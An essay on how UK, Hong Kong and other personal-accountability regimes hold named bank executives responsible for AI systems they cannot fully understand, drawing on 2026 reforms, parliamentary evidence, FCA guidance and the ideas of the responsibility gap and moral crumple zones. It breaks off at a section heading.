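# Senior-manager accountability for technology that executives cannot fully understand

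## How the UK and Hong Kong hold senior managers to account

Under a personal accountability regime, a firm names the executive who answers for each part of its business, and a regulator can act against that executive personally when something goes wrong there. Such regimes developed in finance, mostly in the decade after the banking crisis of 2007–08. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has applied to banks since March 2016, and other countries have borrowed from it. Hong Kong's securities regulator announced a lighter scheme in December 2016. Australia, Singapore and Ireland have since written their own, and all five regimes require someone to answer for technology.

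Suppose a British bank buys a machine-learning system that decides which card payments to block as likely fraud. The chief operating officer, who answers for the bank's technology, spent her career in finance and has never written code. The system starts blocking thousands of ordinary payments, and customers can't pay at tills and petrol stations. The bank's data scientists can examine the system's scores, and the vendor's engineers can examine the model itself. The chief operating officer can't usefully do either, but the regulator will want to interview her. Whether she can have done her duty by relying on people who knew the system better depends on what that duty is. British law on this point is a response to a particular failure.

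### Why Britain built the regime

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, in 2012, after the scandal over the rigging of the Libor interest rate. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), found that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures that happened while they were in charge by pleading that they had not known, or that everybody had decided together. Both pleas worked because under the older rules, the Approved Persons Regime, the regulator vetted people when they took up certain jobs, but nobody had to write down clearly what each of them was responsible for. Investigators had to trace responsibility upwards through emails and committee minutes, and in a large bank the evidence tended to run out well below the most senior managers.

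Mondaq's *UK SMCR Reform* (2025) traces the present regime to that report. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that ministers put much of the detail into statute because confidence in the oversight of finance was low after the crisis.

The UK rules grew out of scandals over rigged rates, mis-sold insurance and reckless lending, not software. But an executive who says she could not have known what a model would do is making the same plea of ignorance that Parliament wanted to close off, although in her case it may well be true.

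### The British machinery, step by step

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct across the whole sector, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

In the UK, a bank cannot permanently appoint anyone to a "senior management function", the regime's term for a designated top job, until the relevant regulator has approved that person. As the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) summarises it, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defines these functions as managing an aspect of a firm's affairs that could have serious consequences for the firm, or for business or other interests in the UK. This definition is based on what a person manages, and their knowledge is assessed separately. The bank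 must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, which includes being competent, and the regulator checks that judgement. The PRA holds that there is no single right background for these posts, so a chief operating officer who comes from finance can pass.

The application comes with a Statement of Responsibilities, which records what that person will answer for. The bank also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. Some duties, such as the controls against financial crime, are "prescribed responsibilities" that a firm must assign to a named senior manager. A committee may still make the decisions, but the documents name one person as responsible for each area, so that a senior manager cannot escape accountability by saying that a decision was collective.

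The conduct rules require nearly all staff to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, deal openly with regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards of market conduct. In retail business, staff must also aim for good customer outcomes. Senior managers have four further rules. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their area is under effective control, and that it complies with regulation. They must delegate only to suitable people and oversee them, a rule that has its own case law. They must also tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

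The regime's certification tier covers less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm. Each year, the firm itself certifies that these staff are fit and proper. About 139,000 people hold such certificates under the FCA's rules, according to Legal 500's *Significant Changes To The Senior Managers And Certification Regime* (2026). They include the people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms, so the regime covers some specialists as well as their bosses.

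The duty of responsibility stands apart from the conduct rules. It makes a senior manager liable for a breach by the firm, and the regulator has to establish four things:

- the person was a senior manager at the time;
- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened;
- the person did not take the steps that somebody in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

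The Statement of Responsibilities is the obvious evidence for the third item, and the parties to a contested case would mostly argue about the fourth. Regulators ask what a competent person in that role would have done in the circumstances, without the benefit of hindsight. The PRA considers how long the manager had been in the post and how much time there was to act. The standard depends on the role, so the chief operating officer's lack of a technical background does not lower it.

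A regulator that proves its case can publicly censure the person, fine them, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also face criminal prosecution and up to seven years in prison. The prosecutor must show that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell far below what was reasonable.

In practice, the duty of responsibility has remained a threat. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a lawyers' briefing on the May 2026 reform bill, says there have been no cases under it. When the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer in 2023, it relied on a conduct rule instead.

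### Who has to prove what

Parliament first intended a harsher rule. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, once the regulator had shown that a bank broke a rule in a manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. Lawyers called this the presumption of responsibility, or the reverse burden of proof. The Commission had recommended it. The argument for it is that the manager knows what she did and why, while the regulator has to piece it together from files.

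The Treasury dropped the presumption in October 2015, five months before it was due to start. At the time, the Treasury was planning to extend the regime from banks to the rest of the financial sector, and it argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate across so many firms. Parliament replaced the presumption with a duty of responsibility in the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, and the duty took effect in its present form that May. Under this duty, the regulator must prove every element.

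This choice matters more when the technology is hard to explain. Under the abandoned rule, the chief operating officer would have had to prove that she did enough about a system whose workings she cannot describe, and every gap in her records would have counted against her. Under current law, the regulator has to say what a competent chief operating officer would have done and then prove that she did not do it. This is hard to prove where no settled practice exists, so guidance is very useful to both sides.

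So far, little of the UK regulators' guidance on reasonable steps deals with AI. The PRA decided in 2026 not to expand its existing guidance. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for guidance by the end of that year on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI, including the level of assurance expected of them, and that the regulators responded by promising to share examples of good and poor practice. In November 2026 the regulators opened a consultation on guidance about cyber risk. The guidance would add no new rules, but A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) expects it to shape how supervisors judge whether a senior manager took reasonable steps.

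### Who holds technology, and what changed in 2026

In banks, insurers and the larger firms that only the FCA regulates (its "Enhanced" tier), the holder of the Chief Operations function, known as SMF24, is usually responsible for technology. The holder is also responsible for internal operations, and may be called the chief operating officer, chief information officer or chief technology officer. A firm can split the function between two people if each actually runs a separate half.

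Other senior managers may also be accountable for the same system. A head of technology may instead hold SMF18, "Other Overall Responsibility", which is for senior executives who run an area that no other function covers. The chief risk officer is often responsible for checking models, and since May 2024 the PRA has expected banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital to name a senior manager for model risk. The head of retail banking runs the card business that the fraud system serves. The map might therefore list two or three colleagues alongside our chief operating officer. Neither regulator has created a separate function for AI.

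The April 2026 reforms did not change this structure, but several are relevant to technology. Most of the reforms took effect on 24 April and a few on 10 July. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) presents them as a way to make the regime more efficient while keeping strong individual accountability.

Under the UK's old rule on temporary cover, a stand-in could hold a senior role for twelve weeks before needing the regulator's approval. Now the firm has twelve weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay in the role until the regulator decides, which may take another three months. A stand-in could therefore be responsible for a bank's systems for nearly six months before the regulator has finished vetting that person. In exchange, the senior manager conduct rules now apply to stand-ins. One respondent to the PRA objected that it was unreasonable to hold an interim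 appointee to the same standard as a permanent one. The PRA replied that it already makes allowance for how long someone has been in the role.

Firms also gained up to six months to notify regulators of changes to Statements of Responsibilities and responsibilities maps. If they make several changes in that time, they need to send only the latest version. The PRA still requires firms to keep the documents up to date "at all times". An investigator who wants to know who was responsible for the fraud system on a given day may therefore depend more on the firm's records than on the regulator's.

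The FCA proposed guidance that an SMF18 holder should have "equal status" to the executive directors, but withdrew that phrase after firms with complex structures complained. It still expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the governing body for the area, so a chief information officer two levels down would not qualify. The FCA also raised certain financial thresholds for its Enhanced tier by 30%, and a firm that leaves that tier no longer has to have a Chief Operations holder.

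The government and the regulators want to make larger changes that would halve the burden of the regime. A Financial Services and Markets Bill, which according to Legal 500 was in committee in the House of Commons in November 2026, would move much of the detail from statute into the regulators' rulebooks. On 22 October the regulators published their plans for using that freedom. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), firms would only have to notify the regulator when they appoint a head of internal audit or the chairs of several board committees. Appointments to the Chief Operations function would still need prior approval because of the operational risks from AI and cyber incidents, and the regulators would review that requirement after two years. The duty of responsibility would apply to both notified and approved managers.

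Other parts of the package would make named executives less directly involved with the technology they answer for. The package would abolish SMF18, although many firms have found it useful for giving influential people real ownership of an area, according to Legal 500. Its responsibilities would pass to the remaining senior managers, and A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) describes rule changes that would let firms rely more on delegation and layered management to demonstrate accountability. The package would also abolish the certification tier, ending the yearly check on the specialists, though firms would still have to employ competent people. Some respondents to HM Treasury had warned that having too few senior functions could leave gaps or overload the remaining managers. The regulators hope to bring the new rules into force in the second half of 2027, if the Bill passes.

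### Hong Kong's Managers-In-Charge

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, which licenses brokers, fund managers and investment advisers, introduced a similar system without new legislation. In a circular of 16 December 2016, it told licensed firms to name at least one Manager-In-Charge for each of eight core functions: overall management oversight, key business lines, operational control and review, risk management, finance and accounting, information technology, compliance, and the prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing. The information technology function covers the design, development, operation and maintenance of the firm's computer systems. A manager may hold several functions or share one with others.

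The board adopts a document that sets out the management structure, and each Manager-In-Charge acknowledges their appointment. The firm sends the Commission the managers' names and an organisation chart, and reports later changes within seven business days. The scheme began on 18 April 2017, and existing firms had three months to file.

Only some of these managers need the Commission's approval. Those in charge of overall oversight or key business lines must be "responsible officers", licensed individuals whom the Commission has approved to supervise regulated business. The head of information technology needs no licence for that role, so the Commission learns who holds it but does not vet them beforehand. British regulators are shortening the list of roles that need their approval, but they consider the equivalent role important enough to keep on it.

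The circular relies entirely on existing liability under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, which lets the Commission discipline anyone "involved in the management of the business" of a licensed firm, whether or not that person holds a licence. The firm's misconduct counts as theirs too if they consented to it, connived at it or it resulted from their neglect. The Commission can reprimand them, bar them from holding a licence, or fine them up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is greater. If the firm commits a criminal offence under the Ordinance, an officer who consented to it, connived at it or was reckless can also be guilty.

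The appointment is mainly useful as evidence, because a head of technology who has signed an acknowledgement will struggle to argue that he was not involved in management. "Neglect" serves roughly the same function in Hong Kong as failure to take reasonable steps does in Britain.

Ireland has moved further towards the British model and now has a statutory duty of responsibility. The two countries may soon diverge on technology, however. In November 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland opened a consultation on cutting the number of roles that need its prior approval from 57 to 23. Legal 500's *Central Bank Consults On Streamlining The PCF List* (2026) lists the Head of Operations among the roles that would be removed because of overlap or redundancy.

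| Jurisdiction | Legal basis and start | Who answers for technology | Regulator's approval beforehand | Ground for acting against the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Statute and regulators' rules; banks from March 2016 | Usually the Chief Operations function (SMF24) | Yes | Breach of a conduct rule, or failure to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breach |
| Hong Kong | Circular resting on existing law; April 2017 | Manager-In-Charge of information technology | No | Misconduct, including the firm's misconduct through the manager's neglect |
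| Australia | Financial Accountability Regime, a statute; banks from March 2024 | Accountable person for information management and IT systems | Registration | Failure to meet accountability obligations, reasonable steps among them |
| Singapore | Regulator's guidelines; September 2021 | Senior managers such as the chief information officer | None under the guidelines | None created by the guidelines; existing law applies |
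| Ireland | Statute; Senior Executive Accountability Regime from July 2024 | Senior roles such as Head of Operations | Yes, with cuts proposed | Failure to take reasonable steps |

### Three ways of not understanding a system

None of the British or Hong Kong rules described here specifies how much the named executive must understand about the technology listed among her responsibilities. The example of the chief operating officer and her fraud system illustrates three kinds of "not understanding", which need different remedies. People who argue about whether she can fairly answer for the technology often treat them as one.

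The simplest reason a senior manager may not understand a system is that she lacks the expertise. Someone at the firm could explain how the system scores a payment, what data it learned from and where the engineers set the threshold for blocking one, but she could not follow the explanation well enough to catch a mistake. Chief executives have long answered for actuarial reserves and tax structures that they could not have worked out themselves. Because the knowledge exists and the firm can get it, she can study, hire a deputy who knows the field, or pay an outsider for a second opinion.

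Opacity is a separate problem, which training the chief operating officer or replacing her with a computer science professor would not solve. A modern machine-learning model may contain millions or billions of numerical settings that a training process has adjusted automatically, and the engineers who ran the training often cannot say why the model blocked one payment and allowed another. They can describe the training data and the design, and measure how often the model is wrong, but no full explanation of its decisions exists. The chief operating officer can still use evidence about how the system behaves and limits on what it can do, such as a cap on the number of payments it may block in an hour before a person checks.

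In other cases, the vendor may know which data went into the model and how it performed in internal tests, but decline to tell the bank because these are trade secrets or because the contract never required it. The bank is then partly responsible for its own ignorance, because it signed the contract. It could have asked for audit rights, test results and notice of changes to the model, and if the vendor refused, it could have bought from another supplier if there was one.

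These conditions have different consequences under a duty to take reasonable steps. An executive's lack of expertise is no excuse, because the standard is what a competent person in her role would do. Opaque technology would be a problem for any competent person in that role, so a regulator could hardly fault her for failing to explain it, though it could ask why she put such a system in charge of customers' payments. If the developer withholds access, the inquiry turns to the earlier negotiation and the decision to buy. A bank that rents a general-purpose AI model over the internet may face all three conditions at once: an executive who is not an engineer, engineers who cannot trace the model's answers, and a developer that does not share its training data.

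## The view that executives can answer for systems they do not fully understand

British regulators think the chief operating officer can answer for her fraud system without being able to read its code. In their view, she must know what the system is for, make sure the bank has controls around it, and check how it affects customers. Four witnesses from the FCA and the Bank of England defended this position at length on 15 October 2025 before the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators.

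### The regulators' case

David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, told MPs that his supervisors are not coders and that he would not expect them to look inside an individual model. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he wants them to ask what the firm designed a product to do and for whom, what results it produces, and which controls the firm has placed on it. If customers are getting bad results, he said, the firm has to correct those results and then find the cause. When the chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the FCA would detect a rogue piece of data in a firm's model, he admitted that it would not.

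Tom Mutton of the Bank of England wants the Bank to approach AI as it does trading books. The Bank cannot check every position in a trading book, so it examines the framework around the book and holds managers accountable for that framework. Since no framework will prevent every error, he also cares about how well a firm limits the damage and recovers.

Both men were mostly describing how a regulator copes with models it does not understand. Their comments apply to the executive only by analogy, since she oversees her engineers roughly as the regulator oversees the bank. But the FCA has about 50,000 firms to oversee, while she has one bank, employs the engineers and can order tests. It seems reasonable to expect her to know much more about the fraud system than the FCA does.

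How well executives need to understand a system depends on what could go wrong, according to Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. John Grady, an MP, told him that the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter thinks even the people who build these systems do not fully know what goes on inside them. Hall agreed, but said the question was what "understand" means. He said understanding has to be "almost full" for a material risk, but not for a small one. For example, an AI research assistant is much less risky than an AI trading agent.

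Taken literally, this would nearly rule out AI for anything important, since nobody fully understands the models and important uses demand nearly full understanding. Hall avoids that result by listing what a firm can do with a model it cannot explain. It can test the model, set bounds on it, compare it with a simplified version, and fit a kill switch. So the understanding he requires for risky uses must be something like thorough knowledge of how the model behaves within set limits. That is still a lot to ask of a chief operating officer whose system can leave thousands of people unable to buy petrol. Mutton added that a firm needs to know when its model has changed, which he thought was among the hardest parts.

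Chris Coghlan, another of the MPs, was reminded of 2007, when he was an auditor at Deloitte in New York checking a major investment bank's models of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans cut up and sold as securities). He had no idea what was in the models, and he is fairly sure that nobody at the bank did either, except possibly the mathematicians who built them. Hall, who worked in the markets at the time, explained that the bundles received high credit ratings because the mortgages in them seemed unlikely to default at the same time, but that this could change.

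The ratings of mortgage securities in 2006 are an awkward case for anyone who wants managers to judge models by outcomes, because the outcomes looked fine until they were disastrous. Watching results works for a fraud system, which makes mistakes every day that customers see, but it works badly for a model that fails once in a decade. A banker in 2006 needed to know which assumption the ratings rested on, and somebody could have explained it to him in one sentence.

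### Two standards in one answer

Grady then asked whether the FCA might create a senior management function for AI. Geale began his reply by saying that "'I did not understand it' is not a defence", because managers should understand what they are deploying or what they are "seeking to achieve".

The "or" joins two different standards. If the chief operating officer must understand what she is deploying, she has to know something about the fraud system, such as what data it learned from, what it is bad at and what would make it fail. If she only has to understand what she is seeking to achieve, it is enough to know that the bank wants to stop thieves without turning away honest customers. She could meet that standard without knowing that the bank uses machine learning.

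Geale was giving a spoken answer, so his choice of conjunction is weak evidence of what he meant. The rest of what he said does not settle the matter either. He next talked about having clear outcomes in mind and being able to measure and demonstrate them, which suggests that knowing the aim and measuring the results would be enough. But he then gave an example from high-cost, short-term credit, where the FCA had taken enforcement action both because a firm "did not adequately understand what was happening in the black box" and because its outcomes were not good enough. That action was against a firm, over algorithms that he distinguished from AI. When Grady asked for a case specific to AI, Geale knew of none.

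To choose the right outcomes to measure, a manager needs some knowledge of how the system works as well as its aim, though far less than a full account of its workings. Suppose the fraud system meets the bank's overall target for wrongly blocked payments, but blocks people who have recently moved to Britain ten times as often as everyone else. A manager who watches only the target will report a success. She or one of her advisers will think to check newcomers only if they know that the system learned from past payments and that newcomers have few of them. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the MPs a similar example of a model that learns to predict the performance of chief executives from nine men and one woman. A data scientist can correct for the imbalance, but only after somebody has thought to look for it.

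Geale is right that ignorance is "not a defence" when the manager could have corrected it. That principle needs qualifying when the system itself is opaque, because even a competent manager may then have no further option except not to use it.

### Innovate Finance's objection

Innovate Finance, the trade body for British financial technology companies, argues that models nobody can explain conflict with the regime. Its worry is presumably that a manager is expected to show that she had her area under control, which is hard when she, her engineers and perhaps the vendor do not know why a model made its decisions.

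Geale's answer addresses much of this, because an executive can control a system without being able to explain each of its decisions. With measured error rates, an hourly cap and an off switch, the chief operating officer controls the risk to customers fairly well, even if nobody can say why the system refused a particular card. If testing cannot bring the risk down to a level she could defend, she can refuse to deploy the system.

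His answer is weaker when the firm owes the customer a reason. Grady raised this too, describing transparency and explainability as an aspect of the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rules requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Rusu, drawing on her earlier work in lending, said the firm should record which variables best predicted each decision and check that the decisions fit what it expected. That suits a credit model with a few dozen inputs but is much harder for a large language model that has processed a customer's emails. Innovate Finance has a valid point here, but the difficulty comes from the firm's duties to its customers and would remain if Parliament abolished personal accountability.

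### Accountability as a reason to ask

The academic version of the regulators' view puts more weight on incentives. Buckley, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, argue that personal responsibility is the best way to keep a human in the loop, and that it should stop managers from using the "black box" as an excuse. A manager who must answer for a system has a reason to demand explanation and testing before she approves it. On this view, whether she understands the system today matters less, because the threat of liability is supposed to make her learn about it. Mutton made a compatible point when he told the MPs that regulators can never be sure everybody understands these models, and must rely on clear expectations, accountability and aligned incentives.

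The argument is convincing when somebody has the knowledge and the manager has not yet asked for it. It is less convincing when nobody can explain the model, because personal liability cannot produce an explanation that does not exist. Liability may still lead the manager to choose a simpler model or to test the current one more. A mid-sized bank that rents a model from one of the largest AI companies may also lack the power to get its questions answered, however strong its incentive to ask them.

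### Those who want the standard in writing

Many people who accept that executives should answer for AI still think the regulators have left the standard too vague. They include a senior regulator. Simmons & Simmons reported in December 2024 that a Deputy Governor of the Bank had asked whether a technology-neutral approach would remain sufficient. The Bank seemed to be considering practical guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI, because the existing guidance was written before machines that make decisions on their own were widespread.

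In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs on the Treasury Committee asked for guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance expected of senior managers. Eight days later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts were calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failures. The law firm HCR Law asked whether it is enough for a manager to understand a tool's general premise and features without a deeper awareness of its complex parts.

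TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, found its members agreed that they wanted clarity about how the regime applies to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are part of the supply chain. But they disagreed about how to provide it. Some liked the idea of non-binding worked examples, while others thought the FCA should clarify only in response to clearly defined problems for which it had evidence.

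Regulators had a reason for holding back. Rusu told the Committee that if the FCA had written a rule for AI early on, it would now be thinking about changing it. She gave the example of credit, which other jurisdictions had labelled a high-risk use, but where the FCA had since seen compelling cases of customers doing better because a lender used AI. This is a good argument against rules that name technologies or ban uses, but a weaker one against guidance on the evidence a manager should hold before approving a system, because managers still need test results and a record of who approved what when the models change.

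The official replies to the Committee came out on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Treasury said existing rules required firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI. The Bank denied the Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach, and cited its 2023 principles on model risk, which apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how its framework, including the senior managers regime, applies to AI. In March, it had also committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice.

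### Whether one executive should own AI

Another way to deal with executives who do not understand AI is to appoint one who does. British regulators raised this possibility in October 2022 in a joint discussion paper, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (DP5/22), and returned to it in a feedback statement, FS2/23. According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, industry argued that existing governance and the existing regime were sufficient, and the regulators agreed.

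The Deputy Governor who wanted to revisit "reasonable steps" also asked whether specific responsibility for AI was needed to create an incentive for meaningful accountability. When Grady asked Geale in 2025, he was doubtful because he thought the present framework would cover responsibility for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that, without a dedicated role, attention in many firms will fall on executives like our chief operating officer.

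A dedicated AI executive could probably understand the engineers, and everybody would know whom to ask. But banks now use AI in lending, fraud control, complaints and trading, so that executive would be answering for purposes that other executives are responsible for. If accountability rests on purpose and outcomes, as the regulators say, the head of retail banking is better placed than an AI specialist to judge the fraud system, because she knows how refusing an honest customer hurts the bank. She might also stop asking about the system once a colleague was responsible for AI.

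Spreading responsibility risks everyone assuming that someone else has it. Hillier suggested to Geale that the chief executive and the chief risk officer would be the main people held accountable. Geale answered that it could also be the head of a business unit, depending on where the AI was. That is a sensible general answer, but for any particular system the bank has to specify in its responsibilities map, before anything goes wrong, which of them is accountable.

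### What the FCA published in October 2026

The FCA met the Committee's deadline by publishing *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and "areas for improvement", on 19 October. It drew on examples collected through an online survey called the AI Input Zone (Ropes & Gray, 2026), its supervision of firms, and AI tests that it runs with them. In July, the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, had found that the existing rules remained fit for purpose (Travers Smith, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

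The publication covers consumers, governance and resilience, and one heading under governance deals with senior managers and reasonable steps. Several law firms have summarised what it asks of them. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) and National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* between them give these points:

- It is good practice for senior managers to be accountable for the AI deployed in their own business areas.
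- They should own its risks from the design stage onwards.
- They need not be experts in all the technical detail, but must understand enough to exercise oversight and challenge.
- They should take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their areas, seeking information and expertise where they need it.

Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA asks managers to understand the *risks* well enough to oversee them effectively. This partly resolves Geale's "or". Managers can no longer rely on knowing only what they are trying to achieve, but they still do not need a full account of how the system works. A later FCA statement, on AI agents that can act for customers, is more specific. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates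 and what controls those risks require, whether they built or bought it.

"Challenge" may prove the most demanding word in the publication. To challenge her data scientists, the chief operating officer must be able to recognise a bad answer. At present she can't, so she falls short until she learns more or finds an adviser independent of the data scientists. Asking a clerk to approve every blocked payment wouldn't solve the problem either. Lewis Silkin notes the FCA's warning that human review can create false comfort and become a box-ticking exercise.

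The FCA gives more guidance on secretive vendors than on opacity. It recommends that firms consider stronger contractual rights so that suppliers tell them about model changes that could disrupt the business, which addresses Mutton's concern. On opacity, it accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, and it criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing that customers get good results. Yet it also lists controls that make decisions explainable among the practices of firms that use AI safely. A firm could perhaps satisfy both positions by telling a customer which facts counted against him without describing the model. Innovate Finance's members would still want guidance for cases where they cannot identify those facts.

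Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) calls the observations "invaluable". LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a reposted Latham & Watkins article, advises firms to map their AI uses against the examples because scrutiny will increase. But a month later, Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the publication "shines little light on regulatory expectations".

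Rundle's complaint is fair on the Committee's question about the level of assurance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples, including 20 short case studies, create no new requirements and leave each firm to judge what is proportionate. The chief operating officer therefore still has to decide for herself how much testing is enough and whether the testers may work for the vendor.

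The examples could still matter in an enforcement case, because both sides would use them as evidence of what competent managers do. The clearest examples concern timing. The FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before they set up governance, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions. A manager who did that after October 2026 would struggle to argue that nobody had warned her. One who followed the good examples could cite them in her defence, but she should keep a dated copy. Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the speech that accompanied the publication, promised that the FCA would keep updating the examples as the technology evolves, and a tribunal would have to judge her by the version she had at the time.

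## The view that naming an executive is unfair or ineffective without understanding

Critics of the regulators' position argue that it is unfair to blame a chief operating officer for a system she could neither understand nor control. They also argue that blaming her is ineffective, because she will respond with paperwork, take the blame for other people, or refuse technology that would have helped customers. These objections need separate answers, because an unfair rule might still work if fear made her order more tests, and a fair rule might change nothing.

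### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. He holds that a person is morally or legally responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it, can decide freely, and has suitable alternatives to choose from.

This condition is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded.

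Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, and he gives five premises:

1. Programmers have lost control of the finished product. They once wrote every line and could find any error, but they cannot do that with a neural network.
2. The machine's surroundings go on shaping its behaviour after it leaves the programmer.
3. Useful machines must keep learning while they work. They learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable.
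4. People often cannot supervise the machine as it runs, because it has more information than they do or works too fast.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

He concludes that holding people responsible for what these machines do would be unjust, and that morality and the law must find a way to deal with the gap. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait.

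Parts of the argument fit the fraud system well, because the model is opaque and no clerk could check each payment while the customer stands at the till. But the bank's model need not keep learning while in use. If the vendor delivers a trained, frozen model, the bank can test the same model that it will run, at least until the next update. The claim that society cannot do without the machine fits even less well. Matthias was thinking of planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, whereas a bank can go back to fixed rules and human reviewers if it accepts more fraud.

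Matthias asks who is responsible for a particular thing the machine did, whereas the British duty of responsibility concerns the steps a manager took or failed to take. He comes close to the regulator's question in a footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as "a different point". For the chief operating officer, it is the main point. A regulator might fine her for launching the system without a cap, but would not fine her because the system refused one customer's card.

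Another of Matthias's footnotes is more awkward for regulators who want to judge models by their results. He says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, does not settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out errors. That is true for the executive stranded in a lift for half an hour, but a good test record can still show that whoever installed the lift acted reasonably. Some customers will then suffer harm that is nobody's fault. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance, and a bank can likewise compensate a customer without finding anyone at fault.

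### Elish and the moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that it would be unjust to blame anybody, whereas Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), worried that people would still blame somebody and would choose the wrong person. Her term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

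One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft lost its usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing while the other was pulling.

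The angle of the wings then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that certification counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so an accident that results from a bad handover can only be counted as the pilot's error.

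Her argument does not obviously count against naming executives, because the people who escape blame in her cases are mostly designers and managers. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money. The press blamed the operators in its headlines. Anyone who finds that unjust has a reason to want a regime that holds the plant's managers accountable.

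The chief operating officer may, however, be in the same position with her vendor as the pilots were with Airbus. If the vendor changes the model without telling the bank, and the new version blocks thousands of honest customers, an engineer at an unregulated company has the most control, but the chief operating officer is the nearest person the financial regulator can reach.

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame fell on its software and its manufacturer, not on the technicians who had typed the commands. By the time the public heard of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, months of inquiry had already established the fault. That suggests a slow investigation is fairer than a quick one. Elish's subject is also public perceptions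 of blame, mainly American ones, not legal liability. A British tribunal that makes the regulator prove its case should assign blame more fairly than press coverage does, but a board that wants to dismiss somebody in the week of the failure may not.

### Culpable ignorance and the power to refuse

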